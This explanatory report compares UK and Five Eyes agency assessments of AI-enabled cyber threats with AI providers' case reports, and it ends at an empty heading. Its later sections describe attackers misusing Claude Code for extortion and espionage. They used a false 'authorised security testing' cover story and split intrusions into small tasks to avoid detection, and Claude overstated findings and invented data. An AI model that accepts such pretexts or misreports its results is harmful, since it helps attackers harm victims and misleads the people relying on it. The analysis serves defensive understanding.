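# National cyber agency assessments of AI-enabled threats compared with AI providers' case reports

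## The two kinds of document and what each can show

National cyber agencies are the government bodies responsible for defending a country against cyber attacks. AI providers are companies that run AI models for customers and can see how people use their service. Since 2024, both have published documents on how attackers use AI to break into computer systems. The agencies publish assessments, which are judgements about a threat and usually about how it will develop. The providers publish case reports, which describe a particular misuse of their model that they found and stopped.

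Government assessments and company case reports often address different questions, so one can be more alarming than the other without the two contradicting each other.

### The agencies and the companies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published three assessments on AI and cyber attacks since January 2024. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the NCSC leads the country's defence against cyber threats. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so its analysts work alongside people who intercept foreign communications.

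Its closest partners are the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US. The heads of all six agencies signed a joint statement on AI in June 2026, which appears on the US National Security Agency (NSA) website as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre belongs to the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to the Communications Security Establishment, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre to the Government Communications Security Bureau. All three parent bodies are, like GCHQ, signals intelligence agencies. The US has two agencies. The NSA is an intelligence agency with a cybersecurity directorate, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian body that helps government departments and private companies protect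 themselves. Because the British and New Zealand centres have the same name, "NCSC" without a country means the British one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most important publisher of case reports among the providers. It labels some of the attackers it finds "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have also published accounts.

### An event and a forecast

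In an assessment, an agency states how likely some general development is. In a case report, a company states that a particular event happened. Here is an invented pair:

> In September, an intruder with no programming skill used an AI model to break into a hospital's network. It is unlikely that most intruders without programming skill will be able to do this before 2027.

The hospital break-in is consistent with the forecast, because it is a single event and the forecast is about most unskilled intruders. If a small minority of them can already carry out such a break-in, we would expect to hear of one occasionally.

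One accurate case report can disprove a forecast that something will not happen at all, but not a forecast that it is "unlikely". If an agency gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. Checking whether the agency gets its odds right would require collecting many judgements with the same wording and counting how many came true.

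An accurate case report can establish that something is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how common that thing is, because a provider can watch only its own service and can't see attackers who use a rival's model or run a free one on their own machines. Counting more cases helps only partly. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These accounts are a far better basis for describing what attackers do with AI than one dramatic intrusion, but they include only the people Anthropic caught, and the attackers it missed may behave differently.

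Government analysts can try to cover those other attackers too, using intelligence that no company has. But readers cannot inspect the classified evidence, so they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Governments also publish documents on the subject that are not assessments. The June 2026 statement is a call to action for boards and executives, and the agency heads who signed it attached no formal probabilities to their warnings. The NCSC's annual reviews combine incident figures with commentary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes evaluations, which can show what a model is able to do under set conditions but not that any criminal has done it. A phrase meant to prompt executives to act does not carry the same weight as a formal judgement, so it matters which kind of document a quotation comes from.

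### The probability yardstick

British analysts use a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. The scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets professional standards for the UK government's intelligence analysts. These are the ranges in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
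| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and "55%" would suggest more precision than the analysts have. The ranges have gaps between them, so no term covers 22% or exactly even odds. Analysts use the scale for past and present events as well as future ones, so they can judge it "almost certain" that something has already happened. They can also rate their confidence in the basis for a judgement separately from the probability of the event.

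The most easily misread term on the probability yardstick is "unlikely", which can sound like a polite no in conversation but means roughly a one-in-four to one-in-three chance. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, used it for fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks in the period to 2027. The yardstick has two lower terms, and the assessment used the lowest, "remote chance", for the prospect that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, which it therefore rated as less probable than automated attacks.

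"Realistic possibility" can mislead in a similar way. It sounds like a small risk, but it means a probability just under 50%.

Some judgements are also conditional. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that defences lag or do not change. The overall probability also depends on how likely defenders are to fall behind and how much risk remains if they keep up, which the yardstick term does not include.

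The yardstick is a British scale, so "unlikely" may not mean the same range of probabilities in an American or Canadian document. In a company's case report, the word may have no fixed meaning.

### Terms for describing an attack

The **attack chain** is the series of stages in an intrusion. Suppose a criminal wants an insurance company's customer records. The first stage is reconnaissance, which means looking for a way in by learning who works there, which systems face the internet and what software they run. The second is entry. The criminal might send an employee a convincing email that leads to a fake login page, which is called phishing, or might attack a flaw in the company's software. The first computer the criminal reaches rarely holds the records, so the next stage is lateral movement, from machine to machine inside the network. The last is exfiltration, or copying the data out.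 In practice, attackers skip stages and go back to earlier ones.

AI can help at one stage of an attack and make no difference at another, so the phrase "AI-enabled attack" is not very informative. It covers everything from a phishing email with better spelling to an attack in which a model carries out every stage.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker may be able to use to get into a system, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability for which no fix exists yet. Once the software's maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a **known vulnerability**, but organisations that have not installed the update are still exposed. To use a zero-day, somebody must discover a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed and often does not know about. Attackers using a known vulnerability instead need to find organisations that are slow to update and reach them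 before they do. An AI model might be a great help with this second task long before it can discover new flaws, so it matters which kind of vulnerability is meant when a report says that AI "exploits vulnerabilities".

An **indicator of compromise** is a technical trace that lets others check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. It might be the internet address of a server the attacker used, or the fingerprint of a malicious file (a short code computed from the file's contents, which is the same for every exact copy). If a provider publishes indicators with a case report, security teams elsewhere can search their own records for them, and a match is evidence that does not depend on the provider's word. Without indicators, outsiders have much less to check. A search that finds nothing does not prove much, since attackers can easily change addresses and alter files.

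**Uplift** is the additional capability or harm that an attacker achieves with AI compared with working without it. Measuring it means estimating what the attacker would have done without AI. A case report can show that an attacker used a model to write malicious software. It is harder to establish whether the attacker would have managed anyway, perhaps a week later with a tool bought from another criminal, and logs of the conversation with the model are usually not enough to tell.

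The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) grades uplift on a scale that rises from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift". Plain "uplift" therefore means more than "moderate uplift". The paper also marks some of the gains for novices as coming "from low base", so a beginner may gain more from AI than an expert does and still be a much weaker attacker.

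### Support, temper and ignore

Three words describe how an agency's judgement can bear on a provider's claim.

An agency **supports** a claim when it makes the same claim itself. If a company reports that its model carried out most of an intrusion with little human help, and an agency then writes that models can now do this, the agency supports the company's claim.

An agency **tempers** a claim when it makes a weaker or more qualified one. For example, it might write that models can handle some stages of an attack, succeed only against poorly defended networks, or still need a skilled person in charge. The agency doesn't have to mention the company or even have had the case in mind.

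An agency **ignores** a claim when it could have commented on it but did not. This is the hardest of the three to establish. An agency that published an assessment in May 2025 could not have addressed in it an intrusion that came to light six months later. Silence also does not count when the subject is outside the document's scope. The NCSC limited its 2025 assessment to cyber intrusion and expressly excluded influence operations, so it had no reason to discuss a company's report on AI-written propaganda. Even when an agency could have commented, its silence does not establish disbelief, because it may hold relevant intelligence that it cannot publish or may not want to appear to endorse a company's account.

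Support is also weaker than corroboration, which requires evidence that does not derive from the claim. An agency that reads a company's report, finds it credible and repeats it has supported the claim without adding new evidence.

### The main documents, January 2024 to November 2026

- **24 January 2024:** NCSC, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, its first assessment on the subject.
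- **February 2024:** OpenAI and Microsoft, reports on state-linked hackers who used OpenAI's models.
- **3 December 2024:** NCSC, Annual Review 2024, with a launch speech by its chief executive, Richard Horne (2024), *NCSC Annual Review launch 2024*.
- **7 May 2025:** NCSC, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, its second assessment.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic, *Threat Intelligence Report*, a collection of case reports.
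- **14 October 2025:** NCSC, Annual Review 2025, a date given by Insurance Times.
- **November 2025:** Anthropic, case report on the attacker it labels GTG-1002.
- **April 2026:** AI Security Institute, evaluation of a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which according to POST prompted an open letter from the government to business leaders.
- **By 17 June 2026:** Anthropic, analysis of 832 banned accounts.
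- **22 June 2026:** Five Eyes agencies, joint statement on AI and cyber risk.
- **8 September 2026:** NSA, FBI and CISA, advisory on Chinese companies' copying of US models through their outputs, listed in news highlights from the NSA (2026).
- **3 November 2026:** NCSC, Annual Review 2026, a date given by the technology trade association techUK in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.
- **3 November 2026:** NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its third assessment, which looks ahead to 2028.

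## How national agencies reach and word their judgements on AI

The NCSC's three assessments come from a team called NCSC Assessment. The team combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources such as news reports. It also takes expert input from the rest of government, companies and foreign partners. The team's short account of its method in the January 2024 assessment reappears almost word for word in the third assessment, from November 2026.

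National agencies do most of the work of reaching and wording their judgements out of public view. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 assessment at CYBERUK, the NCSC's conference, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. So the text was probably first written as a classified document for readers inside government. Officials may have cut passages before releasing it, but the published version doesn't mark any cuts.

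### Judgements without the evidence under them

The 2024 and 2025 assessments give no source for any individual judgement and name no attacks, hacking groups or AI models. In May 2025, for example, the NCSC judged that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research vulnerabilities. The analysts might have learned this from intercepted messages between hackers, a private briefing by an AI company, or both. Readers can't tell which, so they can't tell whether the judgement adds anything to what the companies themselves have published.

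Neither assessment rates the analysts' confidence, although the UK's professional standards allow it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the wording whether an "almost certain" judgement rests on many good sources or a few.

The NCSC states that it uses the probability yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction", but some predictions in its 2025 assessment have no yardstick term. One of them is "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", which sounds certain. The sentence before it rates fully automated advanced attacks as "unlikely", or about 25% to 35%. If both sentences express the same judgement, the chance that skilled people will still be necessary is only about 65% to 75%, so quoting the second sentence alone makes the NCSC sound much surer than it was.

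### January 2024: the two years ahead

The first assessment covered the following two years, but several of its judgements apply to shorter periods. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information or access, and spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a specific person. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

| Judgement in January 2024 | Term | Period |
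|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certain | Two years |
| AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering more effective and harder to detect | Almost certain | No end date |
| Attackers will analyse stolen data faster, making attacks on the UK more damaging | Almost certain | No end date |
| Less-skilled attackers will gain significantly in operations such as spear-phishing | Almost certain | To 2025 |
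| Capable groups will sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay | Almost certain | No end date |
| Only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources will manage the more sophisticated uses | Highly likely | To 2025 |
| Any gain in malware, vulnerability research and lateral movement will go to attackers who are already capable | Highly likely | Near term |
| Organisations will find it harder to install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws | Highly likely | No end date |
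| Better access through AI will add to the global ransomware threat | Likely | Two years |
| Highly capable states hold enough malware to train a model that writes code able to evade security filters | Realistic possibility | January 2024 |
| Expertise, equipment and money will matter less as better models spread | Realistic possibility | Over time |
| The more advanced uses of AI will arrive | Unlikely | Before 2025 |

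The "before 2025" judgement in the last row covered less than a year after the NCSC published it, not the assessment's full two years. An advanced AI-enabled attack in the autumn of 2025 would not have contradicted it.

The first row has a different weakness, which many of the NCSC's judgements share. It gives the odds that attacks will increase but not the size of the increase, so either a 2% rise or a tenfold rise would make it correct. "Almost certain" judgements often have this weakness, because it is much easier to be sure of a direction than of an amount. A company's report of one attacker hitting many victims can fit such a judgement, but it doesn't show whether the NCSC expected anything on that scale.

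The NCSC gave one way to check its forecast when it wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had managed to harness AI. This is a weak test because volume can rise for other reasons, such as more criminals taking up ransomware or a flaw in a popular product exposing thousands of organisations.

The NCSC based all of these judgements on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough during the period in "transformative AI", by which it meant an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. It warned that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for the development of zero-day exploits, and that the assumption needed to stay under review. It also expected AI to help defenders, but said it didn't yet know how far this would limit the threat.

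### May 2025: the period to 2027

The second assessment has more judgements, and most of them use one of the two highest terms on the yardstick. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Critical national infrastructure means the systems a country depends on, such as power, transport and hospitals.

| Judgement in May 2025 | Term | Period |
|---|---|---|
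| Attackers already use AI for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, social engineering, basic malware and processing stolen data | Almost certain | May 2025 |
| AI will make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, so that attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | To 2027 |
| Most groups other than highly capable states will use or adapt commercial and open-source models | Almost certain | Near term |
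| AI tools will help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes | Almost certain | By 2027 |
| The time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, already down to days, will shrink further | Almost certain | By 2027 |
| Skilled attackers will keep experimenting with automating parts of the attack chain | Almost certain | To 2027 |
| Companies that sell intrusion tools will build AI into them | Almost certain | No end date |
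| Attackers will exploit organisations' own AI systems as a way in | Almost certain | No end date |
| A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not | Almost certain | To 2027 and beyond |
| AI will increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, rather than by creating new kinds of threat | Highly likely | To 2027 |
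| The most significant development will be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit writing | Highly likely | To 2027 |
| Skilled attackers who can fine-tune or build models will get better at finding and using zero-days | Highly likely | To 2027 |
| Skilled attackers will use AI automation to avoid detection and work at larger scale | Highly likely | By 2027 |
| Faster exploitation of known flaws will add to the threat to critical national infrastructure or its suppliers | Highly likely | By 2027 |
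| More states and other groups will gain access to AI-enabled intrusion tools | Highly likely | No end date |
| Criminal use of AI will increase | Highly likely | By 2027 |
| Skilled criminals will focus on getting around AI safeguards so that they can sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely | No end date |
| Capable open-source models lower the barrier to building similar ones | Likely | May 2025 |
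| Technical surprise | Likely | No end date |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or do not change | Realistic possibility | By 2027 |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will emerge | Unlikely | To 2027 |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | By 2027 |

In its first assessment, in 2024, the NCSC wrote that AI would mainly help attackers with social engineering. Malware, exploits and vulnerability research would still rely on human expertise, with limited gains for people who were already good at them. Sixteen months later, it expected AI to matter most in vulnerability research and exploit writing, the biggest change between the two assessments.

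The NCSC's 2025 assessment also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, which its 2024 assessment left out. It describes techniques such as prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that its owner did not intend it to follow. The 2025 assessment is more alarming partly because of this wider scope, so counting warnings in the two documents would overstate how far the NCSC's view of AI-enabled intrusion had changed.

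In 2025 the NCSC wrote that "technical surprise is likely", but it put this in the introductory paragraph about scope and not among the key judgements. On the yardstick, "likely" means about 55% to 75%. The NCSC did not define what would count as a surprise, so nobody can score the forecast. It is still a striking change from 2024, when the analysts assumed there would be no breakthrough.

That warning weakens some judgements more than others. The judgement that criminal use will increase is fairly safe, because a surprise is unlikely to make attackers give up AI. Judgements that depend on what AI cannot do, such as the one on fully automated attacks, are most at risk because an unexpected advance could remove such a limit within months.

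The NCSC did not specify whether "to 2027" means to the start or the end of that year. AI can change a lot in a year, and a case report from the summer of 2027 could fall inside or outside the forecast depending on which meaning is used.

The NCSC also strengthened one of the assessment's claims in its press release. The analysts had written that "there is a risk" of AI developers putting an early release ahead of security, but the NCSC told the press that developers "will almost certainly prioritise" speed over sufficient security. "Almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more, while "there is a risk" has no fixed probability. Quoting the press release as the assessment therefore overstates the certainty the analysts expressed.

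### November 2026: the period to 2028

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its Annual Review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, and its third AI assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. The review covers the year to 31 August 2026, while the assessment examines current trends and projects them to 2028. News coverage largely attributed the assessment's forecasts to the review.

The NCSC judgement that drew most attention is that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" (about 80% to 90%) to feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical national infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the warning concerned financially motivated hackers, and named power stations, airports and hospitals as the targets. "AI-powered malware" might mean malicious software that a criminal wrote with a model's help, or software that queries a model while it runs. The prediction would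 come true much more easily under the first definition. Coverage of the launch did not make clear which the NCSC meant, though Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* mentioned writing malicious code among the ways AI can help attackers.

Eastern Eye also reported that the NCSC rates it highly likely that AI will become a more routine part of Russian and Chinese hacking by 2028. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the NCSC thinks state-sponsored attackers, such as those of Russia and China, are highly likely to remain the greatest threat. ITPro also reported that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-source models instead of developing them from scratch. This observation is closer to a company's case report than to a forecast because it describes what hackers are already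 doing, although in ITPro's account the NCSC did not link it to a particular intrusion.

The NCSC made another judgement about the period to 2028 public months before the November documents. In a June 2026 speech quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, its chief executive, Richard Horne, cited "our latest assessment" and rated it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in old technology within critical national infrastructure. The publication date of an assessment can therefore be a poor guide to when its analysts reached their view.

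The review's chapter on AI, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), gives the most general judgement, that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally and highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. A ransomware gang still wants money, for instance, but it may be able to attack more organisations in a week.

### How the wording changes in retelling

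Several accounts of these judgements changed the probability. techUK wrote that AI-powered malware "will likely be used" in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, which is one step down the yardstick from the NCSC's "highly likely". RUSI, the defence think tank, made the same change to the judgement about known vulnerabilities in its account of the June speech, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The two phrases are close enough in ordinary English that a careful writer might swap them without noticing.

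Other accounts changed the claim itself. ITPro's November article said UK infrastructure was likely to suffer "repeated" AI-powered attacks, probably from hostile states, whereas the ransomware judgement concerns criminals and a single attack would fulfil it. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), gave no probability and described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Two years from November 2026 ends in November 2028, which suggests that "by 2028" includes most of that year.

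At the November launch, Horne warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in a speech meant to persuade organisations to spend more on security. "Real prospect" is not a yardstick term, so we shouldn't convert it into a figure just under 50%, as we could with the yardstick's similar-sounding "realistic possibility".

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

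The NCSC kept its view that AI improves existing methods of attack, which it had stated without a probability in 2024 and rated "highly likely" in 2025. At the 2026 launch, Horne attributed the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at far greater scale, and denied that AI had created new ways to attack. This position is more cautious than the headlines suggest, because it implies that familiar defences still work if organisations apply them.

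The NCSC's 2026 judgement on critical infrastructure is more specific than its predecessors. It concerns a single type of attack by criminals, and one case anywhere in the country's infrastructure would make it true. The 2025 judgement of a "realistic possibility" was about critical systems in general becoming more vulnerable to *advanced* attackers if defences lagged or did not change. The move from that term to "highly likely" in 2026 therefore does not show that the NCSC roughly doubled its estimate. The closer predecessor is the 2025 judgement that faster exploitation would "highly likely" add to the threat to infrastructure, which uses the same probability term.

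The greater precision should make it possible to check, by the end of 2028, whether the ransomware attack happened, which nobody could do with a judgement that the threat would increase. Investigators would still have to show that the malware was AI-powered, and a victim or its insurers might not publish enough to settle that.

Comparing the judgements on known vulnerabilities could mislead in the opposite direction. In 2025 the NCSC was "almost certain" that AI would help attackers exploit such flaws by 2027. In June 2026 Horne said "highly likely", one step lower, but he was talking only about old technology in critical infrastructure. A narrow claim can't be more probable than a broad claim that contains it, so the lower term does not mean that the NCSC had become less worried.

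The NCSC named no countries in its 2025 assessment, but by November 2026 it was naming Russia and China, and had seen Russian hackers working with adapted open-source models. In 2025 it had expected only highly capable states to realise the full potential of AI in advanced operations, and most other groups to reuse models that were already available. If Russia is one of the highly capable states, then at least some of those states' hackers have also reused available models.

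The judgements that the NCSC dropped are harder to identify. Journalists report new warnings but rarely mention judgements that an agency has retired, so a judgement's absence from the coverage is not evidence that the NCSC abandoned it. This applies to the "remote chance" of universal access to defensive AI and to the "unlikely" rating for fully automated attacks. Whether the second judgement has held is a separate question that depends on what newer models can do as well as on the NCSC's wording.

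### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

*The AI shift in cyber risk* is a three-page document that the heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote on 22 June 2026. The signatories were Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for the UK, and Nick Andersen of CISA and David Imbordino of the NSA for the US.

People remember the statement for the phrase "months, not years", but the agency heads used that contrast to make two claims. Early in the statement, they wrote that the most advanced AI models would exceed industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence, adding, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This is a bold forecast about technology, and they did not explain what would have to happen for it to come true. Near the end, they wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated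 in months, not years". This claim is about planning, and it would be true even if the technology advanced at a steady and predictable pace, as long as that pace was fast. Anyone who cites "months, not years" should make clear which claim they mean.

The advice is conventional, and the signatories admitted as much, writing that the actions "are not new" but had become urgent. They asked leaders to:

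- disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside, and limit unnecessary access
- install security fixes faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support
- restrict who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly
- rehearse their response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

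They also encouraged organisations to use AI to defend themselves, for example by finding vulnerabilities earlier and monitoring for unusual behaviour. This advice provides little evidence of what AI-enabled attackers can do, because organisations should install fixes promptly whether or not their attackers use AI.

The statement has no yardstick terms, cases or citations. Some of this follows from its purpose, since an executive deciding whether to replace an old system may have little use for the difference between "likely" and "highly likely". But without them, the statement can't be checked in the way an assessment sometimes can. For example, the NCSC judged in 2025 that it was highly likely that skilled criminals would work on getting around safeguards in order to sell AI tools. It expected this to help novices, "from a low base", in opportunistic information gathering and disruptive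 operations. The agency heads wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". The two are consistent, but only the NCSC's judgement specifies which attackers benefit, how they get the tools, what they can do with them and how weak they were to begin with.

Analysts can write a useful assessment that finds little has changed, whereas agency heads issuing a call to action have to point to something urgent. That is a reason to give more weight to the analysts' wording where the two documents differ, though it doesn't make the agency heads wrong. All six put their names to the claim that attackers already use AI to move faster.

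The agency heads described their partnership as "deep and transparent" and stressed that they share information about threats. Much of what convinced one of them may have come from another, so their six signatures are not six independent findings.

### CISA's position

CISA's name is on the June statement and on the September 2026 advisory that it issued with the NSA and the FBI. The advisory covers the copying of US models, which has little to do with how intruders use AI to break into networks. The June statement commits CISA to the general view that AI lowers barriers and speeds up attacks. But its wording had to suit six agencies, so a reader can't tell whether CISA alone would have written something stronger, weaker or more detailed.

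Guidance on securing AI, such as the NCSC's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023), explains how to protect AI systems from attackers. An agency can recommend such protections without judging how often attackers use AI themselves or how much it helps them, so this guidance is no substitute for an assessment of AI-enabled threats.

The joint texts are weak evidence of CISA's own judgement. They show that CISA agrees with its partners about the direction of the threat, but they include no probabilities and none of CISA's own cases. CISA may still have a more detailed view, and it may have published material under its own name.

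## What providers report and how they know it

An AI provider's investigators have a detailed record of what an attacker asked a model to do and how the model responded, which government analysts may lack. The investigators know much less about what happened outside their own service, including inside the victim's network.

### From a flagged account to a published report

Providers run classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse in customers' requests and the model's answers. Investigators can then look into the accounts that classifiers flag. In the espionage case that Anthropic published in November 2025, the attackers posed as security testers and avoided notice long enough to launch their campaign, but the campaign went on for so long that Anthropic eventually detected it.

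Other cases start with outside information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote technology jobs by fraud. The company's investigators found many of the accounts through public reporting, then more through private exchanges of threat information. A case like this rests partly on other people's discoveries, so it shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

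Investigators then search for the same attacker's other accounts and use the logs to reconstruct the operation. This took ten days in the GTG-1002 case, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. There was so much data that the investigators used Claude extensively to analyse it.

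After banning accounts, the company tries to make similar misuse easier to detect. Following the GTG-2002 case, for example, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity and gave technical indicators to key partners. A banned attacker may still open another account, switch to a rival's model or continue without AI.

Providers can publish a case months after they detect it. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and published its report on 13 November. Its September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the earliest disruptions were about nine months old at publication. Anthropic shares some cases with the authorities before publishing them, so an agency could have known about an unpublished case when it wrote an assessment.

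### What the logs show and what they miss

How much a provider can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. If someone asks a chatbot to fix a malicious program, the log contains the question and the answer, and the provider may never learn whether anyone ran the program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can act as an agent, meaning it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Those results pass through the model, so Anthropic's logs can contain information from inside a victim's network, such as a list of its servers or the contents of a stolen database.

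Anthropic's logs leave out anything an attacker does without Claude. An intruder might copy files or install a backdoor by hand. The victim's records might show this, but Anthropic would have to get them from the victim.

The logs also omit attackers' use of other companies' models. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. In cases OpenAI described in October 2025, they typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plans, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group, investigated by Google, that sent its requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. A company that sees only the planning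 might conclude that AI only assisted the attackers, even if another company's model carried out the break-in.

Attackers who use several models can also make the problem look bigger than it is. OpenAI confirmed to Axios that an attacker it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently flagged, so anyone adding up the two companies' cases would have counted that attacker twice.

Some attackers leave no logs with any provider. Another Chinese-linked group, which broke into US medical facilities, ran its own model on cloud computers it had hijacked, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google learned of this even though no AI company was serving the model.

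Attackers can also steal a business's API key, the secret code that connects its software to a model and identifies it for billing. An attacker using a stolen key looks like that customer in the provider's records. Investigators may therefore struggle to tell which requests came from the attacker, and the number of banned accounts may be a poor guide to the number of attackers.

A provider's logs can accurately record false statements, because models sometimes report success when they have failed and attackers sometimes exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI found the people behind a Russian influence campaign had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part. OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the operators' internal reports. Hackers' boasts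 about break-ins call for the same caution.

### GTG-2002: data extortion, August 2025

The criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Unlike most ransomware gangs, the attacker did not lock the victims' files. Anthropic reported that the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

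The attacker used Claude Code at almost every stage. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the attacker move through networks during live break-ins and disguised malicious programs to evade security software. It then sorted the stolen records, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The attacker had supplied a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story about authorised security testing. According to Anthropic, these instructions were only a guide, and Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and what to steal.

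Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", the practice of telling a model what a program should do and letting it write the code. It concluded that one person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not show how many organisations the same person could have attacked without Claude.

Some details are inconsistent or unclear. Anthropic gives the range of the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but puts some above $500,000 in another. The word "potentially" leaves open how many of the 17 organisations lost data, although Anthropic described thefts from several, including a defence contractor and a financial institution. It did not report whether anyone paid. The ransom note and model summaries it published are simulated, so readers cannot examine the originals.

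### GTG-1002: espionage, November 2025

Three months later Anthropic reported a campaign that it considered a clear escalation and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers built a program that divided each intrusion into smaller tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether it worked. After a person approved the attack, Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other machines. It searched databases, judged which information would be useful to a spy and documented its work so that another operator could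 take over. Anthropic saw evidence that the attackers had handed their access to other teams.

Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security. The attackers put most of their own engineering into connecting those tools to Claude, and Anthropic worried that other groups could do the same.

People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's public summary of the same title (2025) said there were perhaps four to six such critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. Overall, Anthropic estimated that AI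 did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, which excludes strategic choices such as picking the targets.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic emphasised different aspects of GTG-2002 at different times, which makes the comparison with that case less clear. In August it stressed that Claude was making strategic decisions. In November, to show how much had changed since that case, it described the humans involved as "very much still in the loop". Both descriptions may be accurate, but Anthropic had no fixed scale for autonomy, so the size of the escalation depends on which features of each case it chose to emphasise.

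### The dispute over GTG-1002

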